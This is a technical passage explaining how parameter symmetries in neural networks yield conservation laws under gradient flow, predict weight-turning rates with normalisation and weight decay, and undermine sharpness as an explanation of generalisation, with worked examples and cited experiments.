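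Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of weights. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures, for 100 passes through the data, with a step size of 0.1, batches of 256 pictures and several strengths of weight decay. For a version without normalisation layers, they tracked the difference in squared weights between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers, and the predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. The match held despite training on random batches because rescaling leaves the output the same for every input, so every batch's gradient satisfies the same constraint.

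However, the formula contains the slopes at every moment of training, which the researchers had to measure as training went on. The match is therefore good evidence that they correctly identified why the quantity drifts, but weaker evidence that the drift can be forecast from the starting weights. The softmax symmetry does allow such a forecast. It conserves a sum of weights, and the settings with a given sum form a flat surface, which a straight step does not leave. The sum therefore changes only through weight decay, in proportion to e^(−λt), so the whole curve can be calculated in advance from the starting weights and λ. The measurements on VGG-16 followed these curves too.

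### Counting the conserved quantities

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, settled whether networks with one hidden layer have conserved quantities beyond those already found. They counted the independent functions of the weights that stay constant under gradient flow on every possible data set. They included only independent functions because, for example, the square of a conserved quantity is also conserved but adds no information.

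The method starts from all the directions in which some training example could push the weights. A function of the weights is conserved if its gradient is perpendicular to all of these directions. The toy network has six weights, and at typical settings of the weights the possible pushes span four dimensions, so there can be at most two independent conserved quantities. Units A and B supply one each, so the list is complete.

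In general, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of r units and no biases has exactly r conserved quantities. Without the ReLU, the network is linear and has r(r + 1)/2 of them, provided that r is at most the number of inputs plus outputs and the weights are not in a degenerate arrangement. With ten hidden units, the ReLU network has 10 conserved quantities and the linear network has 55. For deeper networks, Marcotte and colleagues checked small examples by computer and found no conserved quantities beyond those already known.

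Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the analysis to two widely used designs. They found that the skip connections in residual networks, which add a block's input to its output, leave the block's conservation laws unchanged. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, they found all the conservation laws of a single attention layer, which combines information from different words.

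These counts are possible because a ReLU network's architecture is completely known, whereas physicists may always discover another force. A proof about the network can cover every data set on which anyone might train it.

### Four symmetries but only three conserved quantities

For systems with an action, the modern form of Noether's theorem pairs symmetries with conserved quantities in both directions. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that only one direction holds for gradient flow. Independent conserved quantities always come from independent continuous symmetries, but there can be more independent symmetries than conserved quantities.

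Their argument treats a symmetry as a field of arrows that shows how it would begin to move each setting of the weights. Because the loss does not change along the arrows, they are perpendicular to every gradient that the data could produce. The gradient of a conserved quantity has the same property. Any conserved quantity therefore gives a symmetry, which moves the weights along that quantity's gradient. For w² − a², the gradient is (2w, −2a), and following it for a time t multiplies w by e^(2t) and divides a by the same number, which is rescaling again. (For some conserved quantities the motion runs off to infinity in a finite time, so the symmetry is only partial.)

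To get a conserved quantity from a symmetry, we need the symmetry's arrows to be the gradient of some function. Nguyen and Montúfar use a standard test for this. For every pair of weights, the rate at which the arrow's first component changes with the second weight must equal the rate at which its second component changes with the first weight. The rescaling arrows (w, −a) pass because both rates are zero. The arrows (−y, x), which rotate a plane with coordinates x and y, fail because one rate is −1 and the other is 1. If these arrows were the gradient of a height, a walker following them around a circle would climb all the way and still return to the starting point, which is impossible.

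The 2020 theorem of Kunin and colleagues also required an extra condition on the symmetry, but that condition was stricter than necessary. Nguyen and Montúfar show this with a network that has two weights and the output w₁·exp(2w₂)·x. Adding a number k to w₂ and multiplying w₁ by exp(−2k) leaves the output unchanged. The arrows of this symmetry, (−2w₁, 1), pass the test, and gradient flow conserves w₂ − w₁², but the older condition excludes this case.

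Their main example of the gap is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, so it has eight weights. Let v₁ and v₂ be the lists of incoming weights of the two hidden units, and u₁ and u₂ the lists of their outgoing weights. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

| Change of weights | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|
| Rescale unit 1 | v₁·v₁ − u₁·u₁ |
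| Rescale unit 2 | v₂·v₂ − u₂·u₂ |
| Mix the units by stretching along one diagonal and squeezing along the other, with the reverse change in the outgoing weights | v₁·v₂ − u₁·u₂ |
| Rotate the units into each other, in both layers | nothing new |

All four changes leave the network's function unchanged, and none of them is a combination of the others. The formula for linear networks gives 2 × 3/2 = 3 conserved quantities, so the first three rows already account for all of them.

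Failing the test doesn't prove that the rotation contributes nothing, because multiplying the arrows by a suitable function, or combining them with the arrows of the other symmetries, sometimes produces arrows that pass. The full explanation depends on where training can move the weights when the data change. A car can't roll sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by driving forward and backward while turning the wheel. Similarly, no training example pushes the linear network's weights directly along the rotation, but training on a succession of different data sets can move them in that direction.

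Suppose the network starts with balanced layers, so all three conserved quantities are zero. It trains on one data set, then a second, then a third whose solution is the function the network computed at the start. The three quantities are still zero and the network computes the same function as before, but the hidden units have generally rotated into each other. A function of the weights that changes under this rotation therefore can't be conserved on every data set.

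Nguyen and Montúfar turn this into a general way to count symmetries and conserved quantities. The number of independent symmetries is the number of weights minus the number of dimensions that single gradients span. The number of conserved quantities is smaller by the number of dimensions that can be reached only by combining gradients, as in the parking manoeuvre. In the example with eight weights, single gradients span four dimensions and combinations add a fifth, so there are 8 − 4 = 4 symmetries and 8 − 5 = 3 conserved quantities. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, combinations add no dimensions, so there are as many conserved quantities as independent symmetries.

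The rotation is a symmetry without a conservation law, and both facts are theorems here. Lange needs a case of this kind to argue against Brown. It is only an analogy for physics, though, because the fundamental laws do not resemble gradient flow.

### Why the rotation differs from angular momentum

A planet's motion around the sun also has a rotational symmetry, and there the symmetry does yield a conserved quantity, angular momentum. The difference comes from inertia. A planet's state includes its velocity as well as its position, so planets at the same position can have different angular momenta. Under gradient flow, the weights and the data completely determine the weights' velocity.

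The rotation still constrains the linear network. If a prime stands for a rate of change, gradient flow satisfies

u₁·u₂′ − u₂·u₁′ + v₁·v₂′ − v₂·v₁′ = 0

at every moment. The left-hand side has the form of an angular momentum. But since it is zero for every setting of the weights, it can't distinguish one starting point from another, as w² − a² does. It restricts the direction of each step without preserving any information about where training began.

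Engineers can add inertia to training, and often do. With an option called momentum, each step partly repeats the previous one. In the continuous limit, the weights then obey

d²θ/dt² + τ·dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

which describes a particle that moves with friction τ. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, worked out what this equation conserves. It does have a Lagrangian, so Noether's theorem applies, but the symmetry now has to preserve the kinetic energy as well as the loss. Rotation preserves both. Rescaling preserves the loss but changes the kinetic energy, because it multiplies some velocities and divides others.

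The rotation therefore gains a conserved quantity and the other three symmetries lose theirs. Without friction, the angular momentum of the hidden units stays constant. With friction, it decays as e^(−τt), so multiplying it by e^(τt) gives a conserved quantity that depends explicitly on time. For linear networks with few enough hidden units, momentum lowers the number of conserved quantities from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r − 1)/2, or from three to one for two hidden units. For ReLU networks, the number drops from r to zero because all their continuous symmetries are rescalings.

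In practice, this loss of conservation may matter less than these numbers suggest. Kunin and colleagues found that friction dominates for most common settings, and that the quantities they tracked behave much as they do without momentum, except that the speed of training changes. Their equations also predicted that very strong momentum would make the softmax sum oscillate like a weight on a spring, and they observed this in VGG-16.

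Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train large language models, departs further from gradient flow. It adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's slope. On the first step, this moves every weight by almost exactly the step size, however steep the slope is. In the worked example, w would go from 2 to 2.1 and a from 1 to 1.1, so w² − a² would rise from 3 to 3.2. Smaller steps do not prevent this. The change per step is proportional to the step size rather than to its square, so ten steps of a tenth the size would add up to a similar change. Whether the quantity is conserved thus depends on two design choices, the activation function and the optimiser, but only the activation function affects the symmetry.

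### Changing the activation function

Engineers have replaced ReLU several times, which provides a natural experiment. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and can leave some units permanently inactive, which encouraged engineers to look for smoother functions. GELU became standard in early transformers such as BERT, and the later SwiGLU is now common in large language models such as the LLaMA family.

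GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. This makes it close to ReLU when z is far from zero, but it has no exact rescaling symmetry. A unit with z = 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 0.84 to the output. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes that contribution to 1.00. Tran and colleagues proved that a layer of GELU units has no conserved quantities other than constants. The same is true of SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

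If the earlier example uses GELU instead of ReLU, gradient flow from w = 2 and a = 1 raises w² − a² from 3 to about 3.08 by the time the network fits its single training example. Because there is only one training example, some other function of w and a does stay constant. But that function depends on the input, so it would generally stop being constant if a second example with a different input were added, whereas with ReLU w² − a² stays constant for all inputs.

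SwiGLU restores an exact law by a different route. Each hidden unit has two lists of incoming weights, b and c, and its contribution to the output is

a·SiLU(b·x)·(c·x).

The factor with b acts as a gate that controls how much of the other factor gets through. Because c·x does not pass through an activation function, multiplying c by a number and dividing a by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This is the same rescaling symmetry, but it involves only the ungated branch. Tran and colleagues showed that a SwiGLU layer conserves one quantity per hidden unit, the sum of the squared weights in c minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights, and that no conserved quantity involves the gate's weights.

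| Activation function | Exact rescaling symmetry | Conserved quantities in a layer of r hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes, between all incoming and all outgoing weights | r |
| GELU or SiLU | No | 0 |
| SwiGLU | Yes, between the ungated incoming weights and the outgoing weights | r |

Other design changes also alter the conservation law. If a unit squares its sum, multiplying the incoming weight by c requires dividing the outgoing weight by c², and the conserved quantity becomes w² − 2a². Nguyen and Montúfar proved a general version of this for deep networks whose activation functions are powers. In attention layers, the conserved quantities depend on how the model encodes word order. The original transformer added position signals to the inputs, which leaves the attention layer's conservation laws intact. Many newer models instead rotate pairs of internal numbers by an angle that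 depends on position. Two weight matrices in each attention head determine how strongly words attend to each other. Tran and colleagues' results imply that, in a head of width 128, the rotation cuts the number of conserved quantities linking these matrices from 8,256 to 64.

Tran and colleagues also measured conserved quantities during training. They trained language models of the Qwen-3 design and image-recognising transformers, ten times each from different random starts, using plain gradient descent on either the full data or random batches. By a 2025 bound from Marcotte and colleagues, the average drift should grow no faster than the number of steps times the square of the step size. The measured drift followed this pattern in both attention and SwiGLU layers. Nguyen and Montúfar likewise found that a language model could learn while approximately preserving its conserved quantities,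 but that preservation deteriorated for some groups of weights in long training runs.

Large networks train well with either ReLU or GELU. Exact conservation in the hidden layers can't be necessary for this, since BERT's GELU layers have no conserved quantities. For the same reason, it can't explain any other behaviour that ReLU and GELU networks share.

An approximate law could still have an effect, because GELU resembles ReLU, and w² − a² changed by less than 3% with GELU in the example above. BERT's attention layers also kept their own symmetries when the activation function changed. Successive generations of models also differed in size, data and training method, so the history of adoption can't isolate the effect of the activation function. A better comparison would train copies of one network by plain gradient descent in small steps, changing only the activation function. With ReLU,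 unit A's outgoing weight should stay above 2 on any data, up to a small error from the finite steps, but no exact law keeps it there with GELU.

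## Normalisation layers and the predicted rate at which weights turn

Under gradient flow, w² − a² keeps the value set by the starting weights. Normalisation layers create a symmetry called scale invariance. Together with weight decay, this symmetry can be used to predict the angle through which a unit's weights turn at each training step. The formula for this angle, by contrast, contains neither the data nor the starting weights.

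### What a normalisation layer does

A normalisation layer usually sits between a unit's sum and its activation function. In batch normalisation, the layer collects the unit's sums for all the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the sums for five pictures are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the layer passes on −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. (It then usually multiplies these by one trained number and adds another.)

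If the unit's incoming weights all become ten times as large, the sums become 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The mean is now 50 and the standard deviation 20, so the layer passes on the same five numbers as before. Writing w for the list of incoming weights, the loss satisfies

L(cw) = L(w)

for any positive c. Rescaling symmetry needs a compensating change in the outgoing weights, but here nothing else has to change. Only the direction of w affects the output, and its length |w|, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, has no effect.

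Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to keep the range of each unit's inputs steady during training, so the symmetry was a side effect. Most language models use related layers that divide the numbers within a single example by their overall size. This makes a layer's weights scale invariant as a whole, but not unit by unit.

### Why the weights grow longer

As with rescaling, the rate of change of L(cw) at c = 1 must be zero:

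w·∇L(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so doubling the length of the weight vector halves the gradient. A spiral ramp around a pillar has both properties. Its height depends only on the direction from the pillar, so the steepest way down is at right angles to the line from the pillar. At twice the distance from the pillar, the ramp is half as steep because the same drop is spread over a path twice as long.

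Gradient flow would keep |w| constant. A finite step of size η goes off along a tangent, and by Pythagoras's theorem

|w_new|² = |w|² + η²|∇L|².

Finite steps can only increase |w|, whereas they can move w² − a² in either direction. Let G be the gradient's size when the weights have length 1, so that |∇L| = G/|w|. A step then turns the weights by about η|∇L|/|w| = ηG/|w|² radians. If η is 0.1, G stays at 1 and the weights start with length 1, then the first step turns them by about 0.1 radians. After 4,000 steps their length has reached 3, and each step turns them a ninth as far as the first step did.

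*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports this slowdown in a 32-layer image classifier. Without weight decay, the ratio η/|w|² for the first layer fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data.

### The balance with weight decay

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, which changes the squared length to

|w_new|² = (1 − ηλ)²|w|² + η²|∇L|².

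The length stops changing when the shrinkage cancels the growth. Ignoring the tiny term (ηλ)², this happens when 2ηλ|w|² = η²|∇L|², or

η|∇L|/|w| = √(2ηλ).

The left-hand side is the turning angle. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, or a little over half a degree.

The predicted rate doesn't depend on the data because the length of the weights adjusts to the steepness of the gradient. In the example with G = 1, the length settles at about 3.16, and each step turns the weights by 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01. If the data made the gradient twice as steep, the weights would turn faster at first, but they would also grow faster. Their length would settle at about 4.47, and each step would then turn them by 0.1 × 2/20, which is again 0.01.

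Engineers adopted weight decay to prevent overfitting, because they thought smaller weights give a simpler function. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer does not change the function, so weight decay there affects the speed of learning instead.

In this derivation, scale invariance establishes only that the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. Finite steps make the vector longer, weight decay makes it shorter, and the formula applies only once these two effects balance. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, 2020) calls the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate and suggests that the number of steps to equilibrium is inversely proportional to it. In the example, the gap between the vector's squared length and its final value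 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 5,000 steps.

### Tests on image classifiers

In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the length converges if G changes slowly enough. They then measured the angles in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, which they trained on the ImageNet photographs with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. The formula predicts 0.0063 radians per step for these settings. With momentum of strength α = 0.9, the prediction becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), or 0.0046. In the layer they examined, the measured angle settled at the predicted value both with and without momentum.

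The formula also implies that every normalised layer should turn at the same rate, whatever its size or position. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained ResNet-50 by plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 and tracked the ratio |∇L|/|w| in each layer. The ratios differed at first but quickly converged to the predicted value of √(2λ/η), about 0.045, and stayed there.

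Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. In the most informative test, Wan and colleagues cut it tenfold at three points, and the angles in the later stages fell below the prediction. The theory can explain this shortfall. The balanced length is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, so the weights have to shrink by a factor of 1.78 after each cut, and weight decay shrinks them more slowly when the learning rate is lower. Wan and colleagues therefore divided the weights by 1.78 at each cut. Scale invariance meant that this could not change what the network computed, but the angles now stayed close to the prediction throughout. The same correction worked for Mask R-CNN, a network that locates objects in photographs.

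### One symmetry, several turning rates

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the turning rate for several optimisers. The table applies its formulas to the same product, ηλ = 0.00005, with the usual momentum settings.

| Optimiser | Predicted angle | Radians per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | √(2ηλ) | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum α = 0.9 | √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) | 0.0073 |
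| AdamW with momentum β = 0.9 | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) | 0.0023 |
| Lion, which uses only the signs of the averaged slopes | √(πηλ) times a factor set by its momentum | 0.0015 |
| Adam with a penalty on squared weights | Depends on the size of the gradient | No single value |

The network and its scale invariance are the same in every row. The last row differs from AdamW only in how it shrinks the weights. AdamW shrinks them directly, while the last row's penalty adds to the slopes, which Adam then rescales. In an 18-layer image classifier, the turning rates of different layers varied about thirtyfold with the penalty but were similar with AdamW. AdamW was also about half a percentage point more accurate, and forcing the layers to turn at equal rates roughly eliminated this difference.

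Kosson and colleagues tested the formulas for momentum on ResNet-50 and those for AdamW on a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. They added normalisation to the GPT-2 model to make each unit's weights scale invariant. All the scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted rates.

However, layers without the symmetry often came close too. The last layer of ResNet-50 is not scale invariant, but it turned only somewhat more slowly than predicted, and the ordinary GPT-2 also turned at roughly the predicted rate. The derivation treats training as a random walk, on the assumption that the random choice of examples dominates each step. Scale invariance makes the gradient exactly perpendicular to the current weights, but with thousands of weights, a random step is almost perpendicular even without it. This may explain why the formula also works fairly well without the symmetry.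 Its success is therefore weaker evidence for the role of the symmetry than it first appears.

### How the learning rule breaks the symmetry

Scale invariance does not govern the whole of training, because the length of the starting weights can affect how the loss changes. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, trained two copies of VGG-11, a small image classifier, after rescaling the weights of one. Both started with the same loss, but their losses then followed different curves.

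Their explanation treats training as the motion of a particle, with the loss as its potential energy and the learning rule as its kinetic energy. Gradient descent with steps of size η approximately follows

(η/2)·d²θ/dt² + dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The first term acts like inertia and disappears in gradient flow. As with rescaling, multiplying the weights by c preserves the loss but not the kinetic energy, which changes by a factor of c². So the learning rule breaks a symmetry that the loss has. Tanaka and Kunin extended Noether's theorem to such cases, where it gives the rate of change of the quantity that would otherwise be conserved. Here that quantity is |w|², and the result is the growth derived above from Pythagoras's theorem, now with momentum and weight decay included.

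Tanaka and Kunin also argue that the broken symmetry is useful. Steep gradients lengthen the weights, and longer weights turn more slowly, so |w|² acts as a running record of recent gradients that moderates later steps. Its formula has the same form as the one in RMSProp, an optimiser that engineers designed for this purpose. To test whether the effect matters, they trained VGG-11 while resetting the weights to their original length after every step. At a learning rate of about 0.001, resetting made almost no difference, but at 0.03 the networks whose weights could grow were more accurate.

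### Current language models

Scale invariance holds only approximately for many of the weights in large language models. For AdamW, the balance still predicts that the length is proportional to √(η/λ) and that the turning rate depends on ηλ, so doubling η and halving λ should double the length and leave the turning rate unchanged. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, compared a run with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 to one with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, and the attention weights they measured were about twice as long in the second run.

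Defazio used the same reasoning to explain why the gradient in a language model with 120 million weights more than doubled towards the end of a long training run. The balanced ratio √(2λ/η) rises as engineers lower η. When Defazio reduced λ in step with η to keep the ratio constant, most of the increase disappeared and the loss was lower.

This prediction also helps engineers choose learning rates for large models. They often find the best learning rate η on a narrow network, then follow a popular rule and divide it by m for a network m times as wide. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that, in LLaMA-style models with up to a billion weights, this worked well only if the weight decay λ was also multiplied by m. That keeps ηλ the same, so the weights of both networks eventually turn at the same rate.

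The balance is less informative about early training. According to *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026), the size of the weights late in training follows √(η/λ), but their earlier peak also depends on how consistently training pushes them in one direction, and that consistency may vary with the data.

Some engineers now set the turning rate directly. Wen and colleagues' Hyperball method fixes the length of each weight matrix and of each update, and doesn't need weight decay. They combined it with Muon, a recent optimiser, in models with 1.2 billion weights. To reach the same loss, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text, and Muon with ordinary weight decay about 10% more. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, likewise found that fixing the length controls the turning from the first step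 and makes weight decay unnecessary. Tanaka and Kunin's networks did worse with fixed lengths, but they fixed only the length of the weights, so a steep gradient still caused a large turn. Wen and colleagues also fixed the size of each update.

### Keeping the symmetry but changing the gradient

Attention layers compare a list of numbers called a query, computed for one word, with lists called keys, computed for other words. Many models first divide each query and key by its own size, which makes the weights that produce them scale invariant. This symmetry normally guarantees that the gradient is perpendicular to those weights. In an experiment reported in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) kept the division but calculated the gradient as if the divisor for the queries were a constant. This did not change the network's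 output for any given weights, so the symmetry remained, but the altered gradient was no longer perpendicular to the query weights.

In a language model with 17.65 million weights trained with AdamW, leaving the divisor out of the query weights' gradient made them end with a length of 36.5 instead of 8.6 and turn about half as far per step. The key weights, whose gradient still included the divisor, were only about 4% longer. The usual formula fails here, but a version that allows for the measured angle between the updates and the weights predicted the final length to within 10%. Even the standard updates were not exactly perpendicular to the weights, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately.

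The altered gradient also raised the model's test loss by 0.060, which corresponds to about 6% more uncertainty about the next word. Slower turning alone was not enough to cause this increase. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the part of the alteration that points along the query weights, the weights again grew several times longer and turned about half as far per step, but the test loss rose by only 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. The loss rose clearly only when they kept the other parts, which change the directions of the queries and the gradients that reach earlier layers.

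## Rescaling and the claim that flat minima generalise

Rescaling symmetry undermines a popular explanation of why trained networks generalise, that is, why they perform well on examples outside their training data.

### The flat-minimum explanation

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Large networks have many minima that fit the training data equally well, but some generalise much better than others. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces one explanation to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Weights there can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description, and simpler networks are less likely to fit accidental features of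 the training data. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima than training with small ones, and gave worse results on new data.

Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, often as the largest curvature of the loss at a minimum. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the weights move a small distance d from the minimum in the direction of greatest curvature, the loss rises by about ½ × sharpness × d².

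### One function with two values of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling symmetry to challenge this explanation. A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show how. Its output is a·relu(wx), and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. For positive weights, half the squared error is

L = ½(aw − 1)².

The weights a = 1 and w = 1 fit the example perfectly, and so do a = 0.1 and w = 10. The second pair is a rescaled copy of the first, so the two networks give the same output for every input and must generalise equally well.

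At any minimum aw = 1, and the Hessian is

| | a | w |
|---|---|---|
| a | w² | 1 |
| w | 1 | a² |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which rescaling moves the weights, along which the loss doesn't change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that such flat directions come partly from how the weights represent a function rather than from the function itself. The other eigenvalue is the sharpness, which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. Adding 0.01 to a raises the loss by 0.00005 for the first pair and by 0.005 for the second.

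With a = 0.001 and w = 1000, the sharpness would be about a million. Dinh and colleagues proved that in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, a minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as we like. So whenever one network generalises better than another, the better one has a rescaled copy that computes exactly the same function but is sharper than the worse one.

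Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness differently, by the size of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever aw is between 0.9 and 1.1. This region is a strip along the hyperbola aw = 1, which extends to infinity and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region has infinite volume at every minimum of these networks where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

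Rescaling a and w while keeping aw = 1 can't reduce the curvature, a² + w², below 2. Normalisation layers remove this limit. If multiplying a group of weights by c leaves the loss unchanged, it divides the curvature with respect to those weights by c², so the minimum looks flatter as the norm of the weights grows.

### What the counterexample rules out

A network's error on new data depends only on the function it computes. Networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness, so sharpness alone cannot explain that error, and neither can any other quantity that changes under a parameter symmetry. Similarly, the value of the potential φ at a point cannot explain how a charge moves there, because that value depends on the choice of gauge.

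The argument leaves room for a correlation, because training does not choose among equivalent weights at random. At the minima in the example,

(a² + w²)² = (w² − a²)² + 4.

Gradient flow conserves w² − a², so the starting weights determine the sharpness of the minimum it reaches, even when the learned function is the same. Weight decay shrinks w² − a² towards zero and brings the sharpness close to 2. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that conserved quantities correlate strongly with the sharpness of the final minimum in small two-layer networks. If engineers start and train a set of networks in similar ways, most of the remaining differences in sharpness might reflect differences between the functions the networks learn. Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima found by standard training tended to be flatter when they generalised well. To turn this correlation into an explanation,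 defenders of flatness have to show why training picks particular weights from each equivalent set, or replace sharpness with a quantity that is the same for all the weights in a set.

### Measures that respect rescaling

Most defenders of the claim have looked for a better measure of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its size instead of by a fixed distance. Raising both weights in the example by 1% raises the output from 1 to 1.0201, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10. The adaptive sharpness is 2 in both cases. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* instead measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which tracks how much changing the weights alters the network's predictions.

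A different approach keeps ordinary sharpness but combines it with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses both to derive a guarantee about errors on new data. Rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. For weights before a normalisation layer, sharpness and squared length change by exactly inverse factors, so making the weights ten times as long divides the sharpness by 100 and multiplies their squared length by 100.

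The new measures respect the symmetry and so avoid Dinh and colleagues' objection, but whether they track generalisation has to be tested. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of trained models, using a rank correlation that compares every pair of models. The correlation is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

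The correlation was close to zero or negative in 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, whose error rates ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. It never exceeded 0.04 in 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, although the copies' error rates on one set of harder sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, fine-tuned with different settings, the flatter ones consistently did worse on sketches and other images unlike those used for fine-tuning.

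Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter minima. A high learning rate often helps a network generalise when it trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can damage useful features learned earlier. This would explain why the correlation changes sign. It also fits their results for 200 small ResNet image classifiers, where sharpness correlated well with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but poorly across the whole set.

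They also give a theoretical reason to doubt that one measure could work everywhere. Their example is a simple network that multiplies each input by a coefficient, the product of two weights, and adds up the results. With standardised inputs and a suitable scaling, the average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case version is the largest of those values.

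| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Rescaling changes neither measure, but they differ on which network is flatter. A low sum favours solutions that use few inputs, which helps if only a few inputs matter, while a low maximum favours solutions that rely on the inputs evenly, which is better if many matter. Rescaling symmetry can therefore rule out a measure, but choosing among the remaining measures requires knowledge of the data.

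The best evidence that flatness helps generalisation comes from experiments that intervene on it. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. The experimenters used relative flatness, another measure that rescaling does not change. When they penalised flat solutions during training, generalisation came much later. Manipulating neural collapse, a tendency of examples from the same class to end up with nearly identical internal representations, caused no such delay. An intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation across trained models, although the penalty may have changed more than the flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes that researchers interpret sharpness through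 the complexity of the learned function instead of always preferring flatter minima.

### The larger symmetry of attention layers

Adaptive sharpness was designed around rescaling, but attention layers have a larger symmetry. The query and key weights affect an attention layer's output only through their product, as do the value and output weights, so each pair has the same mixing symmetry as a network with no activation function. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that these symmetries make half the weights redundant in a single attention layer with square weight matrices.

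A small example shows why adaptive sharpness fails here. Suppose a score depends on two query weights, g = (g₁, g₂), and two key weights, h = (h₁, h₂), through the sum g₁h₁ + g₂h₂. The sum should equal 1, and the loss is again half the squared error. Take g = (1, 1) and h = (0.5, 0.5). Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives g ≈ (1.41, 0) and h ≈ (0.71, 0), which leaves the sum at 1.

| Weights | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
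|---|---|---|
| g = (1, 1), h = (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 |
| g = (1.41, 0), h = (0.71, 0) | 2.5 | 2 |

Ordinary sharpness changes under rescaling but not under rotation. Adaptive sharpness allows each weight to change in proportion to its size, so rescaling leaves it unchanged, but it does change under rotation because rotation redistributes size among the weights.

da Silva and colleagues constructed a measure, geodesic sharpness, that stays the same under the full symmetry. They treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and ask how fast the loss can rise as we move from that point to others. To do this, they exclude movement along the symmetry directions, measure distance with a ruler that adjusts to the current weights, and follow the shortest paths under that ruler instead of straight lines. In the network with weights a and w, such a path multiplies both weights by the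 same factor. It takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (0.1, 10) to (0.11, 11), and the output rises to 1.21 either way. For attention layers they had to approximate the paths. More than one ruler respects the symmetry, so they tried two.

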